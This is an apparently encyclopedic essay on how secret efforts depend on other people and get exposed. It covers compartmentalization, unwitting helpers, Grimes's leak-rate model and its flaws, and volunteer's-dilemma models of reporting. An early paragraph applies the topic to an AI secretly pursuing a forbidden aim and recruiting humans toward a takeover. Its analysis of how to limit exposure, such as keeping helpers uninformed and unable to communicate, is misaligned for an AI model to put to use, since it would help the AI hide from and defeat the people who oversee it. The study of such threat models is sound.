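# Secrecy and the number of people involved: exposure risk, recruitment and unwitting helpers

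## Why secret efforts need other people, and how people expose them

A secret effort is an undertaking whose planner hides it from people who would stop or punish it. Examples include coups, frauds, covert state programmes and, more harmlessly, surprise parties. Most secret efforts need more than one person, and anyone who can help can also reveal the secret. The usual remedy is compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the information needed for their own task. Witting participants know the real purpose, while unwitting helpers do part of the work without knowing it. However, a helper who does not know what the work is for may not notice that it is going wrong, and helpers who cannot talk to one another cannot combine what they know. What the planner fails to learn for these reasons is called the "knowledge cost".

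An artificial intelligence (AI) system that pursued an aim its developers or a government would forbid would face the same difficulty. Where it lacked machines and sensors of its own, it would need people to do physical work and report what they saw on site. It would have to hire, question or recruit them, and any of these contacts might expose it. How much this dependence would hinder an AI takeover is disputed.

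### What other people supply

Secret efforts most obviously need other people for their labour, and almost as obviously for their access. Niccolò Machiavelli, the Florentine official and political writer, discussed both in the early sixteenth century, in the chapter on plots against rulers published as Standard Ebooks' *Of Conspiracies*. He observed that a lone assassin runs no risk of betrayal before the deed, since he has told nobody. In his reading of history, group plots were the work of people who held high rank or were close to the prince, because others could not get near him or find anyone who would stay loyal to them.

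Planners also need what other people know. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) pointed to knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle, which stock is surplus, or which ship will sail half empty. Nearly everyone has some of this knowledge. Others can benefit from it only if they leave the decision to the person who has it or secure that person's active cooperation. It cannot reach a central authority as statistics, because statistics lump together items that differ in location and quality. Hayek was arguing against central economic planning and did not discuss plots, but someone who directs a secret effort is also a central planner in his sense, and has fewer people to ask.

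Keeping people uninformed does not always lead them to act wrongly, as an example in Hayek's paper shows. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economize without knowing whether a mine has closed or a new use has appeared. They can do this because they already know their own ends, and the price gives them the one fact they lack. An unwitting helper is in a comparable position only when the instructions contain everything that matters to the task. If the right action depends on something the planner did not foresee, the helper has no similar signal to supply the missing information.

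Some knowledge cannot be fully put into words. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts from "things that we know but cannot tell", such as how to keep one's balance on a bicycle. He accepted that people can teach such skills, but argued that the teaching always leaves a gap, which the pupil has to bridge by discovering something the teacher was unable to tell him. Recognition works in the same way. In one of Polanyi's examples, Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice Gold and recognized him only from a film of him walking about. Tacit knowledge of this kind cannot be passed on in a document, so a planner who needs it needs the help of someone who has it, usually for some time.

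### Four counts of the people involved

There are several ways to count the people involved in a secret effort, and people arguing about secrecy often mix them up. Suppose a daughter plans a surprise birthday party for her mother and asks twelve relatives and friends to help. Nine accept and three decline.

| Count | In the example | Number | What they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| People approached | The relatives and friends she asked | 12 | The purpose, even if they declined |
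| Witting participants | The daughter and the nine who accepted | 10 | The purpose |
| Unwitting helpers | A baker, a florist, the caretaker of the hall, and a colleague who swaps a shift with the mother | 4 | Their own task |
| Bystanders in a position to notice | Two neighbours who see boxes arrive, and a friend who does the mother's accounts | 3 | Whatever they happen to see |

The counts overlap because the nine who accepted appear in the first two rows. Ten people are knowingly working on the party, thirteen know about it, and twenty could give it away.

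In real cases the differences can be far larger. Machiavelli retells how the Aetolians, a Greek people, sent a commander named Alasamenes to Sparta with 230 soldiers, supposedly to help its tyrant Nabis. Of the 231 men, only Alasamenes knew that the real purpose was to kill Nabis, which he did. By contrast, more than fifty people knew of the Pazzi family's plot against the Medici in Florence.

Confusing the number of people involved with the number who know the secret has distorted at least one well-known estimate. In 2016 the physicist David Grimes published a model that calculates the chance of exposure from the number of participants and a yearly leak rate. For the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings, he used the agency's peak employment, 411,000 people. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that this counts everyone on the payroll as a conspirator. He sees no clear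 reason why more than a few hundred people would have been in a position to leak the truth, which would make Grimes's figure too high by three orders of magnitude. Hagen acknowledges that his own number is only an intuition. He quotes the philosopher M R. X. Dentith, who makes the more general point that a conspiracy can look big while few of those involved know its aim.

However, involving fewer people who know the secret does not reduce the number of bystanders who could discover it. In a footnote, Hagen cites Ted Goertzel's remark that Soviet astronomers and others around the world tracked the Moon flight. None of them worked for NASA, and the Soviet astronomers would have had good reason to announce a hoax. The size of an institution does not determine the number of bystanders either. Between 1932 and 1972, the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in the Tuskegee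 study, concealing the disease from them and leaving it essentially untreated. Its doctors published results in medical journals throughout, so anyone who read those journals could in principle have noticed. Hagen presumes that far fewer people could have discovered the scope of the US National Security Agency's (NSA) surveillance. He concedes that the number of people who could discover a secret is hard to measure, although it matters more than the size of the institution.

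### The routes to exposure

Machiavelli held that plots come to light through disclosure or conjecture, and that disclosure results from treachery or folly. His examples and later ones suggest four ways that plots are exposed.

A participant may disclose the effort on purpose, out of conscience, fear or hope of reward. Machiavelli argued that this happens often because planners recruit discontented people, who can then become contented by selling the secret. Arrest can also lead to disclosure. When Nero's men questioned two members of Piso's conspiracy about a long conversation between them, the two gave different accounts, and they confessed under torture.

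Someone who is approached but doesn't join knows the secret and has no share in the gains, so they may report it. Epicharis, who knew of Piso's plot, told a naval captain about it, hoping he would help, but he went to Nero instead. In the party example, this is the aunt who declines because she thinks surprises are cruel, and then warns the mother. Dai and Handley-Schachler, in a passage on accounting fraud that Hagen quotes, give such people, along with the conspirators themselves, as a reason why fraud by several people is easier to detect.

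People also expose secrets by accident. The sons of Brutus, negotiating with the envoys of the exiled king Tarquin, spoke where a slave could hear them, and the slave accused them. A man helping to plan a surprise party for his mother makes a similar mistake if he includes her in the group message about it.

Finally, outside detection means exposure by someone who took no part in the secret effort, such as an auditor, a victim or an investigator. That person may still work for the institution involved. Frederic Whitehurst exposed misconduct in the crime laboratory of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), where he worked, but Hagen, following Dentith, notes that he had not taken part in it. Similarly, Peter Buxtun, who made the Tuskegee study public, was a worried employee of the health service but was not one of the people running the study.

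One of Machiavelli's cases fits the scheme badly. The day before he was due to kill Nero, the conspirator Scaevinus made his will, freed his slaves, and told his freedman Milichus to sharpen an old dagger and prepare bandages. Nobody had told Milichus about the plot, but he worked out the purpose of his errands and reported his master. He was an unwitting helper until he guessed, and he had more evidence than any neighbour or auditor because the evidence was in his own tasks. Compartmentalization can keep a helper from learning the plan from the planner, but not from inferring it from the work.

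On any of these routes, an effort is exposed only when people able to stop or punish it learn of it and believe it. Epicharis denied the captain's accusation so firmly that Nero let her go. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged that his employer was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress took an interest, but by Hagen's account nothing much happened until Edward Snowden produced documentary proof of NSA surveillance years later. Klein's case is better evidence than the supposed confessions about President Kennedy's assassination that Hagen also cites, because nobody has established that there was a true secret to confess.

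### Exposure and failure

A secret effort can succeed even if it is later exposed. Coady (2018) makes this point in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, replying to the two legal scholars' claim that government action in open societies rarely stays secret for very long. Their examples were the surveillance of Americans without court orders under President George W. Bush and the torture of prisoners at secret sites of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Coady answers that both stayed secret for many years, long enough to do great harm and arguably as long as the government wanted. Sunstein and Vermeule's own definition refers to powerful people who hide their role "at least until their aims are accomplished". When Coady wrote, nobody responsible had been punished, and the only person who had gone to prison over the torture programme was a CIA whistleblower.

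Hagen reports the same argument from Coady's earlier work and considers the reply that exposure is itself a kind of failure. The reply is much stronger when the question is whether a decades-old plot could still be hidden today than when it is whether a planner could achieve his goal. Hagen adds that plots needing only brief secrecy are a poor guide to plots needing lasting secrecy, because their planners may have designed them differently.

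A plot can also fail without being exposed first. More than fifty people knew of the Pazzi plot and none of them gave it away before the attack, which Machiavelli considered almost miraculous. The attackers killed Giuliano de' Medici, but his brother Lorenzo survived and the family kept control of Florence.

If the result of a secret effort cannot be reversed, secrecy has to last only until the effort achieves it, but if the benefit depends on continued concealment, as in a long-running fraud, the risk of exposure lasts as long as the benefit does. Historical cases are good evidence of how exposure happens but weak evidence of how often it happens for either kind of effort. Coady points out that people outside a conspiracy can cite it only after someone has exposed it, so the known cases are a skewed sample.

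### Answers and unrequested corrections

A planner learns from other people by asking them questions, and also from corrections that the planner did not know to ask for. A case from experimental physics shows the difference clearly, although nobody in it was hiding a purpose.

The sociologist Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, followed attempts to repeat a Russian measurement. The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal measures how slowly its vibrations die away. To find it, physicists hang the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it vibrating and time the decay. A group at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 4 × 10⁸ for about twenty years. Until the summer of 1999, nobody elsewhere had got above about 5 × 10⁷. A team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov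 then worked for a week in Glasgow and left a piece of sapphire behind. The Glasgow team tried twenty suspensions over three weeks and reached only about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to Checkhov, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and told them that the piece he had left was not as good as he had said.

Checkhov's presence in the room helped the Glasgow physicists more than that answer did. They had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before each run, and he halved the time because exploratory runs did not need the best vacuum. He kept his suspensions as short as possible, while they had been hanging the crystal on long ones of the kind a full-scale detector would use. Instead of their steel piano wire, he used fine silk greased with lard or the natural grease of his own skin. He would also carry on measuring for days, whereas they tended to accept a value after several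 runs had agreed on it. In June 1999, during his second visit to Glasgow, the team measured a Q above 10⁸.

A book by the Moscow group had already mentioned pork fat and shown a short suspension, but a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic. Collins calls the underlying problem mismatched salience. The two sides attend to different variables, so the expert does not realize what needs saying and the learner "does not know the right questions to ask". More careful questioning would not have solved this, because the Glasgow team had no reason to suspect that the thread's length mattered.

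Collins does not discuss helpers who don't know the purpose of their work, so what follows is an inference from a single case. Checkhov could correct the Glasgow team because he knew what they were trying to measure and knew that their results were too low. An assistant told only to hang a crystal and run a pump for two and a half hours could have answered questions about the pump. He might also have pointed out that the clamp was cutting the thread, since he could have seen that while working. But he would have had no grounds for saying that the pumping took too long or that the thread should be shorter, because those judgements require knowing what the work is for. An uninformed helper is therefore least able to offer corrections that nobody has asked for. A planner who wants such corrections usually has to tell someone the purpose, which increases the number of people who can disclose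 it.

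## The leak-rate model and what its data support

If everyone who knows a secret might reveal it, it should be possible to calculate how long a group of a given size can keep it. The best-known attempt is Grimes's *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted to test four popular claims: that NASA faked the Moon landings, that climate change is a hoax, that health bodies are hiding harm from vaccines, and that drug companies are suppressing a cure for cancer. Each claim, as he understood it, requires many people to have kept quiet for years. He calculated how likely that was, using a leak rate taken from three real scandals.

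His model covers only exposure by insiders, whether deliberate or accidental. He excluded detection by outsiders, reasoning that it could only make exposure more likely.

### From one person's silence to the whole group's

Grimes assumes that participants generally try to keep the secret, that leaks are rare and independent of one another, and that a single leak is enough to end the effort. Let p be the leak rate, the chance that one participant exposes the effort in one year. The chance that this person stays silent for the year is 1 − p. If N people take part, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them leaks is

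φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Grimes uses φ as the yearly hazard of the whole project. If the hazard is constant, the chance of getting through t years without exposure shrinks exponentially, and the probability of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt).

Suppose that fifty people share a secret and each has a 0.2% chance of leaking it in any year. The chance that somebody leaks in a given year is 1 − 0.998^50, or about 9.5%. After five years, L is about 38%.

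Independence is a strong assumption, because people who are thinking of speaking out often watch what others do and what happens to them. In some models, such as the one in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), the decision to report depends on the expected penalty. Grimes acknowledges that he leaves out motives and interactions, and suggests that later work could simulate individual participants. He also holds p constant over time because he lacks the data to vary it. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, the science writer Robbins (2017) doubts that p is constant, since some secrets matter less as the years pass and people have less reason to guard them.

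### Three scandals and a leak rate

Nobody can observe p directly, so Grimes worked backwards from cases that had come to light. For each case he took the number of people involved and the years until exposure, and assumed that L had reached at least 50% by then. Setting L to exactly 50% gives e^(−φt) = 1/2, so φ = ln 2 / t. Putting that into the first formula and solving for p gives

p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N).

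The first case is PRISM, the NSA programme for spying on internet users that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The second is the Tuskegee syphilis study. The third is the FBI forensic scandal, in which analysts gave misleading scientific testimony in criminal trials. The fourth column below gives the hazard, ln 2 / t, which does not appear in Grimes's paper.

| Case | People counted | Years to exposure | Hazard of the whole project, per year | Leak rate p |
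|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.12 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.03 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.12 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

The lowest of these leak rates is about one leak per 244,000 person-years. Robbins remarks that if people were this discreet, there would be no word for gossip. Grimes meant the figure to be low, to give the supposed conspirators the best possible case, so he chose large headcounts and long durations, which both lower p.

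The headcounts are rough, as Grimes explains. For PRISM he used the entire staff of the NSA, although he thought far fewer would have known about it. He had no historical staff figures for the Public Health Service, so he used its current number of officers, which he believed to be a substantial overestimate. Only 28 FBI agents specialized in the hair analysis at the centre of the forensic scandal, but Whitehurst's disclosures concerned the whole department, so Grimes counted the modern forensic staff.

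The durations also depend on judgement. Grimes dated the FBI scandal from 1992. If he had dated it from the laboratory's founding in 1932, p would have been 2.11 × 10⁻⁵, less than a tenth of his figure. Keeping the six years but counting only the 28 hair analysts raises p to about 4.4 × 10⁻³. Estimates of the leak rate from a single scandal can therefore differ by a factor of about 200.

Hagen objects most strongly to the dating of Tuskegee. The study began in 1932, but Grimes counted from 1947, when doctors knew that penicillin cured syphilis and still withheld it, because he held that the study became unethical only then. Hagen replies that deceiving the men was wrong from the start, and that the ethics are irrelevant to how long people kept the secret. With 40 years instead of 25, p falls to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, below Grimes's "best case". Grimes's main results change little, however. The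 Moon hoax would reach a 95% chance of exposure in about 4.5 years, compared with 3.7 at his own rate.

A more basic problem is that one exposure date is weak evidence about a hazard, even when everyone agrees on the date. If Grimes's model is right, half of all projects come to light before L reaches 50%, so his p is not the lower bound he calls it. By the usual statistical standard, a single wait of six years is compatible with any yearly hazard from about 0.004 to 0.6. This range reflects only chance, not uncertainty about headcounts.

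### What the model predicts

Grimes used the lowest of his three leak rates to calculate how long each supposed conspiracy would take to reach a 95% chance of exposure. He counted everyone employed by the relevant bodies as a participant. The last column below, which is not Grimes's, shows what the same leak rate would give if the hazard were N × p. The reason for this change is given later.

| Supposed conspiracy | People counted | Years to 95%, Grimes | Years to 95% if hazard is N × p |
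|---|---|---|---|
| Faked Moon landings | 411,000 | 3.68 | 1.8 |
| Climate fraud, published climate scientists only | 29,083 | 26.77 | 25 |
| Climate fraud, with scientific bodies | 405,000 | 3.70 | 1.8 |
| Vaccine cover-up, US and world health bodies only | 22,000 | 34.78 | 33 |
| Vaccine cover-up, with drug companies | 736,000 | 3.15 | 1.0 |
| Suppressed cancer cure | 714,000 | 3.17 | 1.0 |

He also calculated how many people could take part if the chance of exposure had to stay at or below 5%. The limit is about 2,500 people for five years, 1,257 for ten years and 125 for a century. His text gives the five-year figure as 2,521 and his table gives 2,531, but the formula produces 2,521.

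These limits are less precise than they look, because they depend almost entirely on which scandal is used to estimate p. With the FBI rate instead of the PRISM rate, the limit for five years drops from about 2,500 people to 42. A plan involving 200 people would be within the limit at the PRISM rate but not at the FBI rate.

Grimes concludes more broadly in his abstract that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable". His best-case rate does not support this. At that rate, a conspiracy of 1,000 people would take about 170 years to reach an even chance of exposure. At the FBI rate it would take about three years, but Grimes deliberately excluded that rate from his predictions.

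### A probability used as a rate

Four of the six results in the table lie between 3.15 and 3.70 years, although the largest group is almost twice the size of the smallest of those four. They are this close because the first formula is flawed. The quantity 1 − (1 − p)^N is the chance that at least one person leaks in a year, so it cannot exceed 1, but Grimes uses it as a hazard, meaning the expected number of exposures per year, which can be larger than 1. With φ capped at 1, L can never exceed 1 − e^(−t), so it takes at least ln 20, or 3.0, years to reach 95%, even if everyone alive knows the secret.

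The expected number of leaks in a year is N × p. For small groups, this is close to φ. When N × p is 0.12, for example, φ is 0.113. For the Moon hoax, with 411,000 people, N × p is 1.68 but φ is only 0.81. Using N × p instead of φ as the hazard shortens the time to a 95% chance of exposure from 3.68 years to 1.8. The flaw therefore makes large conspiracies look more durable than Grimes's own assumptions imply, and correcting it strengthens his case against them.

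Five years later, in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) applied the model to claims that the pandemic was a hoax or a pretext. This time he worked in weeks and set p at 7.69 × 10⁻⁸ a week, which is the old yearly figure divided by 52, with some rounding. He estimated that if 2,125,673 telecommunications employees were hiding a link between 5G signals and the disease, the chance of exposure would reach 95% in 20 weeks. The yearly formula would have given 156 weeks for the same people. Working in weeks lowers the floor from three years to three weeks, so the problem hardly matters in practice, but a sound formula would give about the same answer in either unit.

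The 2021 paper also allows the number of participants to grow. Grimes fitted a curve to the count of COVID-19 publications and assumed that each paper added three new people to the plot. A plot involving only public health bodies, with 52,765 staff, would take 171 weeks to reach an even chance of exposure, but including the growing number of researchers would shorten that to 50 weeks.

### When the group shrinks

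Some secrets concern a single event and need nobody new to maintain them, so the number who know falls as people die. Grimes tried to allow for this in 2016 by replacing N with the number still alive at time t. For 5,000 people with an average age of 40, his curve for L rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell.

That cannot be right, because L is the chance that exposure has happened by a given date, and nobody can undo an exposure. Three days after publication, a reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed this out in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, and compared the falling curve to dead patients coming back to life. Robbins explains that if half the participants have died after ten years, Grimes's formula gives the answer for a group that had been half the size from the start, and so ignores the extra risk of the earlier years.

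Grimes accepted the point within hours. In the published correction, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced φt with the accumulated hazard, the sum of φ over every moment up to time t:

L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt), with the integral running from 0 to t.

Every curve now rises or levels off. Calculated from the corrected formula, the curve that had peaked at 38% instead climbs slowly to about 56%. Grimes also changed one of his size limits. He had written that a single-event conspiracy passes a 5% chance of exposure at around 650 people, and he changed this to 1,328 people within ten years. The first limit applied to all time and the second to a single decade, so the larger number does not mean that secrets are easier to keep. Without a time limit, the corrected formula gives roughly 380 people.

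The main results did not change, since they assume a group of constant size and the largest conspiracies fail before many members die. Robbins still objected on the journal's site, arguing that without the part on shrinking groups, all that remained was a standard probability curve and a value of p that three data points could not support. The economist Richard Tol agreed that there were too few observations to support any conclusion. Chris Bauch, the editor who had handled the paper, replied that applying the curve to conspiracies was new, that three estimates of p were better than none, and that Grimes had used the lowest. His last point is fair for the hoaxes, but it does not show how p behaves in general.

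### Whether the hazard grows with the group

Grimes's model makes the hazard of exposure nearly proportional to the number of people, at least until the cap takes effect, but his three cases do not show this. The only quantity observed in each case is the time to exposure, which determines only the hazard for the project as a whole. These hazards are about 0.12 a year for 500 people, 0.03 for 6,700 and 0.12 for 30,000, so they do not rise with size.

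The leak rates come from dividing these hazards by the headcounts. PRISM and the FBI scandal have the same hazard because Grimes gave both six years. Their leak rates differ sixtyfold only because the headcounts are 30,000 and 500. The close agreement between PRISM and Tuskegee doesn't confirm the leak rates, because 30,000 people for 6 years and 6,700 people for 25 years happen to give similar totals of person-years, and neither headcount was measured.

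One could also fit the same data by assuming that the hazard doesn't depend on the size of the group. At a constant hazard of 0.12 a year, a Moon hoax would take 26 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure, and at Tuskegee's hazard it would take more than a century. This isn't a serious rival theory, because adding people who know a secret should at least sometimes add risk. Hagen accepts that a larger conspiracy is more prone to exposure, other things being equal. But other things are seldom equal. A large organization may select its people more carefully, watch them more closely or tell each of them less, and any of these would make p fall as N rises.

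A secret known to 411,000 people would need a leak rate of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ to have an even chance of lasting fifty years. That is some 120 times lower than the lowest of Grimes's estimates, so his conclusion is fairly safe for any claim that really does require hundreds of thousands of witting participants. His three cases provide almost no guidance on efforts involving tens or hundreds of people, which are the ones most planners would consider. Robbins notes that none of the three involves a group of ten or twenty.

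### Who counts as a participant

Many of the objections concern N, the number of people involved. In *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, Dentith (2019) argues that Grimes looks only at the size of a conspiracy and ignores its structure, even in his own cases. NSA staff need not have known that anyone had obtained their data illegally, and FBI agents who relied on forensic evidence may not have known that it was dubious.

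Dentith also complains that Grimes counts whole institutions both when he estimates p and when he applies it to the Moon landings. A high headcount makes each person look more discreet in the first step, but makes exposure look more certain in the second. The two errors cancel only if the same fraction of people knew in both cases, and there is no reason to expect that.

The effect is very large. Hagen guessed that a Moon hoax would have involved a few hundred people. With 300 people, the chance of exposure would take around 2,400 years to reach 95% at the PRISM leak rate, and 42 years at the FBI rate. The prediction also depends on how many people at the NSA knew about PRISM, which Robbins thinks could have been hundreds or even tens. If that number was also 300, the leak rate would be a hundred times higher than Grimes's, and the chance of the hoax being exposed would reach 95% in 26 years.

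Grimes anticipated part of this, writing that if some staff did not know of the deception, only those with adequate knowledge should count towards N. He allowed that this might apply to political conspiracies but rejected it for scientific ones. He argued that anyone working with the data would have to know, because otherwise other scientists would examine the results and expose the fraud. In 2021 he repeated the reply in stronger terms, saying that the appeal to compartmentalization "fails utterly" in medical science, where researchers check one another's claims. He cited how scientific investigation defeated the tobacco industry's efforts to undermine the evidence on smoking and cancer.

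This reply has some merit, since scientists do catch frauds. However, it relies on outsiders finding flaws in other people's data, and Grimes left outside detection out of his model. The rate at which NSA staff leaked their employer's secret doesn't measure how quickly a stranger would spot a fabricated dataset. Hagen adds that a small group could adjust some numbers without leaving any sign for reviewers to find, and that reviewers who like a result may not look hard. The reply also doesn't cover everyone in the headcounts, because a NASA employee with no access to flight data could not have checked it.

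In a radio debate that Hagen describes, Grimes and Andrew Wakefield disagreed widely about how many people a cover-up would need. Wakefield, whose retracted article had hinted at a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, alleged that US government scientists had covered up such a link, a charge that was never accepted. Grimes replied that such a plot would need 25,000 to 50,000 active collaborators, while Wakefield said it had taken five. Grimes tested his 2021 results against other values of N, but the smallest was 25,000.

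Dentith's other main objection is that Grimes set out to measure leaks by participants, but none of his three scandals came to light that way. Whitehurst and Buxtun detected the wrongdoing from outside, and Dentith puts Snowden in the same category because he discovered the surveillance and regarded himself as an outsider to it. Hagen partly defends Grimes on the grounds that all three men came from within or around the institutions concerned, and such people are more likely than the general public to find out what is going on. Snowden was a contractor, though, so he may not be among the 30,000 staff whom Grimes counted.

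If Dentith is right, no witting participant leaked in any of the cases. The cases could then show only that such leaks were rare, not how rare. They would be evidence about people nearby who notice something wrong, and a planner can do much less to limit the number of such people.

### The cases that never came to light

Every project in Grimes's sample ended in exposure, and a project that stayed secret could not have been included. Coady's point that the known cases are a skewed sample applies fully here, because the skew affects the leak rate used in all the predictions.

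A hazard is the number of exposures divided by the total years that all such projects ran, including the hidden ones. Suppose that for every project exposed after six years, nine others of the same size ran for six years and stayed secret. The true hazard would be one exposure in 60 project-years instead of one in 6, and p would be a tenth of the figure calculated from the exposed project alone. Nobody knows the real ratio of hidden to exposed projects. Hagen argues that intelligence agencies presumably run covert operations all the time and that leaks seldom ruin them, which suggests many hidden successes, although he cannot count operations that stayed secret.

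Grimes conceded in 2016 that this bias might make his estimates of p too high. He thought they were more likely to be too low, because his other assumptions tended to lower them and because even small conspiracies such as Watergate had come to light quickly. Watergate is another exposed case, so it does not address the bias. The argument from his other assumptions is stronger. If only 300 of the 30,000 NSA staff knew about PRISM, counting them all made p a hundred times too low, and it would take 99 hidden projects for each exposed one to cancel that out. Whether Grimes's rate is too high or too low therefore depends on the share of counted staff who knew the secret and the ratio of hidden to exposed projects, and his data cannot be used to estimate either. Studies with better sampling have to start from records that include more than scandals.

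Hagen's shorter argument, which he regards as decisive, is that the Tuskegee study lasted 40 years even though, by Grimes's own count, 6,700 people were in a position to reveal it. Given that precedent, he says, nobody can safely dismiss a theory that involves a few thousand people over a few decades. This argument counts against the sweeping statement in Grimes's abstract but not against his model, because at his best-case rate a group of 6,700 has about a one in three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years. A single case also shows only that a secret this widely shared can last that long, not how often one does.

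### Disclosures that changed little

Grimes's remaining assumption is that any leak by a participant ends the effort. Hagen considers it false and draws on two of Grimes's own cases. Before Snowden, Mark Klein described NSA surveillance, and Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, who both worked for the agency, also disclosed relevant information. Drake informed Congress, went to a newspaper reporter after official channels failed, and then faced prosecution. Hagen says the mainstream press took little notice.

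The Tuskegee study has a similar history. Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose it before he succeeded in 1972. A group of African-American professionals, including Bill Jenkins of the Public Health Service, wrote an editorial condemning the study and sent it to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but nothing happened. Grimes knew that others had raised ethical questions earlier, but used 1972 because the abuses attracted attention that year.

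This choice makes the objection less damaging to his estimates than to his description of them. He measured the time until a disclosure succeeded, so that time already reflects the disclosures that failed. His p therefore combines the chance that someone speaks with the chance that people with the power to act believe them. Applying it elsewhere is a problem because the second chance varies a great deal. Tuskegee's doctors had published their findings, so nobody could deny the study once people looked, but most secret efforts leave no such record. Hagen also cites Fletcher Prouty, the liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, who described how planners divided up their plans partly so that any single leak would do limited harm. A participant in such a project who talks may have little evidence for the story.

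The FBI case fits the assumption worst. Grimes started it in 1992 because Whitehurst began writing to his superiors about the laboratory's methods that year. Whitehurst sent them several hundred letters by 1997, and they ignored him. The six years from which Grimes calculated his highest leak rate therefore began with a disclosure, and they measure how long the FBI held out against one employee's complaints.

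## Models of reporting, recruitment and divided work

Grimes gave every participant a fixed leak rate, whatever the others did. However, people who could report a secret effort often know that others could too, and may prefer to leave it to them. Each extra witness then makes the others less likely to report it, so the chance that somebody does may not rise at all.

### When anyone could report

In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Diekmann described a game that can be applied to a secret effort. N people know about the effort, and each decides whether to report it without seeing what the others do. If at least one reports, everyone in the group gains b, for example because a danger at their workplace ends. Each person who reports loses c, for example by missing a promotion, and c is smaller than b.

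A lone witness would report, because b is larger than c. When there are two or more witnesses, each does better to stay silent and avoid c if someone else will report, but to report if nobody else will. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. The only equilibrium in which all the witnesses use the same strategy is for each to choose at random, staying silent with probability q.

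To find q, compare the two options. Reporting yields b − c for certain. Silence yields b unless all N − 1 others also stay silent, so on average it yields b(1 − q^(N−1)). People will choose at random only if the two options are equally good, which requires

q^(N−1) = c/b, or q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

The chance that nobody reports is q^N, which equals

(c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

The table shows the results when the cost of reporting is half the benefit. For comparison, the last column gives the chance of silence if each person reported with a fixed probability of 50%, regardless of the others.

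| People who know | Chance that each reports | Chance that nobody reports | Chance that nobody reports at a fixed 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% | 13% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% | 3% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 50% | practically zero |

More witnesses can therefore mean less reporting, but the chance of silence never rises above c/b. With ten witnesses, reducing the cost from half the benefit to a tenth of it lowers the chance of silence from 46% to 8%, a bigger change than adding people produces.

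The expected number of reports also levels off as the group grows. At this cost it is about 0.7, whether a hundred people know or a hundred thousand. This is one way the hazard of exposure could fail to grow with group size, as in Grimes's three cases, although nothing in those cases shows that witnesses were waiting for someone else to report.

Diekmann pointed out that this equilibrium is poor for the witnesses, since each gets b − c on average, the same as if they had simply reported. He found a definite answer to what a rational person should do only when the players can talk freely. Diekmann (1993) notes that the game also has N equilibria in which exactly one person acts, but that players usually can't reach them without coordination. A planner who stops helpers from talking to one another therefore also stops them from agreeing on who should report.

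The random equilibrium becomes hard to believe when people have different amounts to lose. Suppose one witness would lose the equivalent of 20% of the benefit by reporting, and the other 80%. In equilibrium, each witness reports just often enough to leave the other indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so the one with little to lose reports 20% of the time and the one with a lot to lose reports 80% of the time. Real people would more likely expect the witness with less to lose to speak up. The formula is more useful as a warning that silence can persist in large groups than as a prediction of how often it will.

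### Where the dilemma applies

Diekmann's formula applies only when everyone knows of the effort and knows that the others know, one report is enough, and each person would rather somebody else made it. Each person must also choose without seeing what the others do. When they can see, they must decide how long to wait, as Weesie (1994) explains in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each person holds back in the hope that someone else will report first, but the delay leaves them worse off. If a planner needs secrecy only for a short time, a late report may do no more damage to the plan than no report.

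Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, found that the chance that nobody volunteers rises with the size of the group, even when people can volunteer anonymously and only one of the volunteers has to act.

The assumption that everyone would rather leave the job to someone else is less secure. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) found that between 15% and 36% of subjects in an experiment on small gifts of money wanted to be the one who helped. If 15% of witnesses felt that way about reporting, a random group of ten would have a 20% chance of containing no such person, and a group of twenty would have a 4% chance. Larger groups would then be harder to keep quiet. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that laboratory tests generally confirm that each person volunteers less in a larger group, but typically do not confirm that the group as a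 whole fails more often. However, giving up a few dollars is very different from accusing an employer, so these results may not apply to reporting.

One report is often not enough, as the Tuskegee and FBI laboratory cases showed. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) covers games in which at least k people must volunteer, and volunteers bear the cost even if too few others join them. If it takes two reports to convince anyone and nobody else will report, a lone reporter achieves nothing and still bears the cost c. Everyone staying silent is then an equilibrium however small the cost, which it never is when one report is enough.

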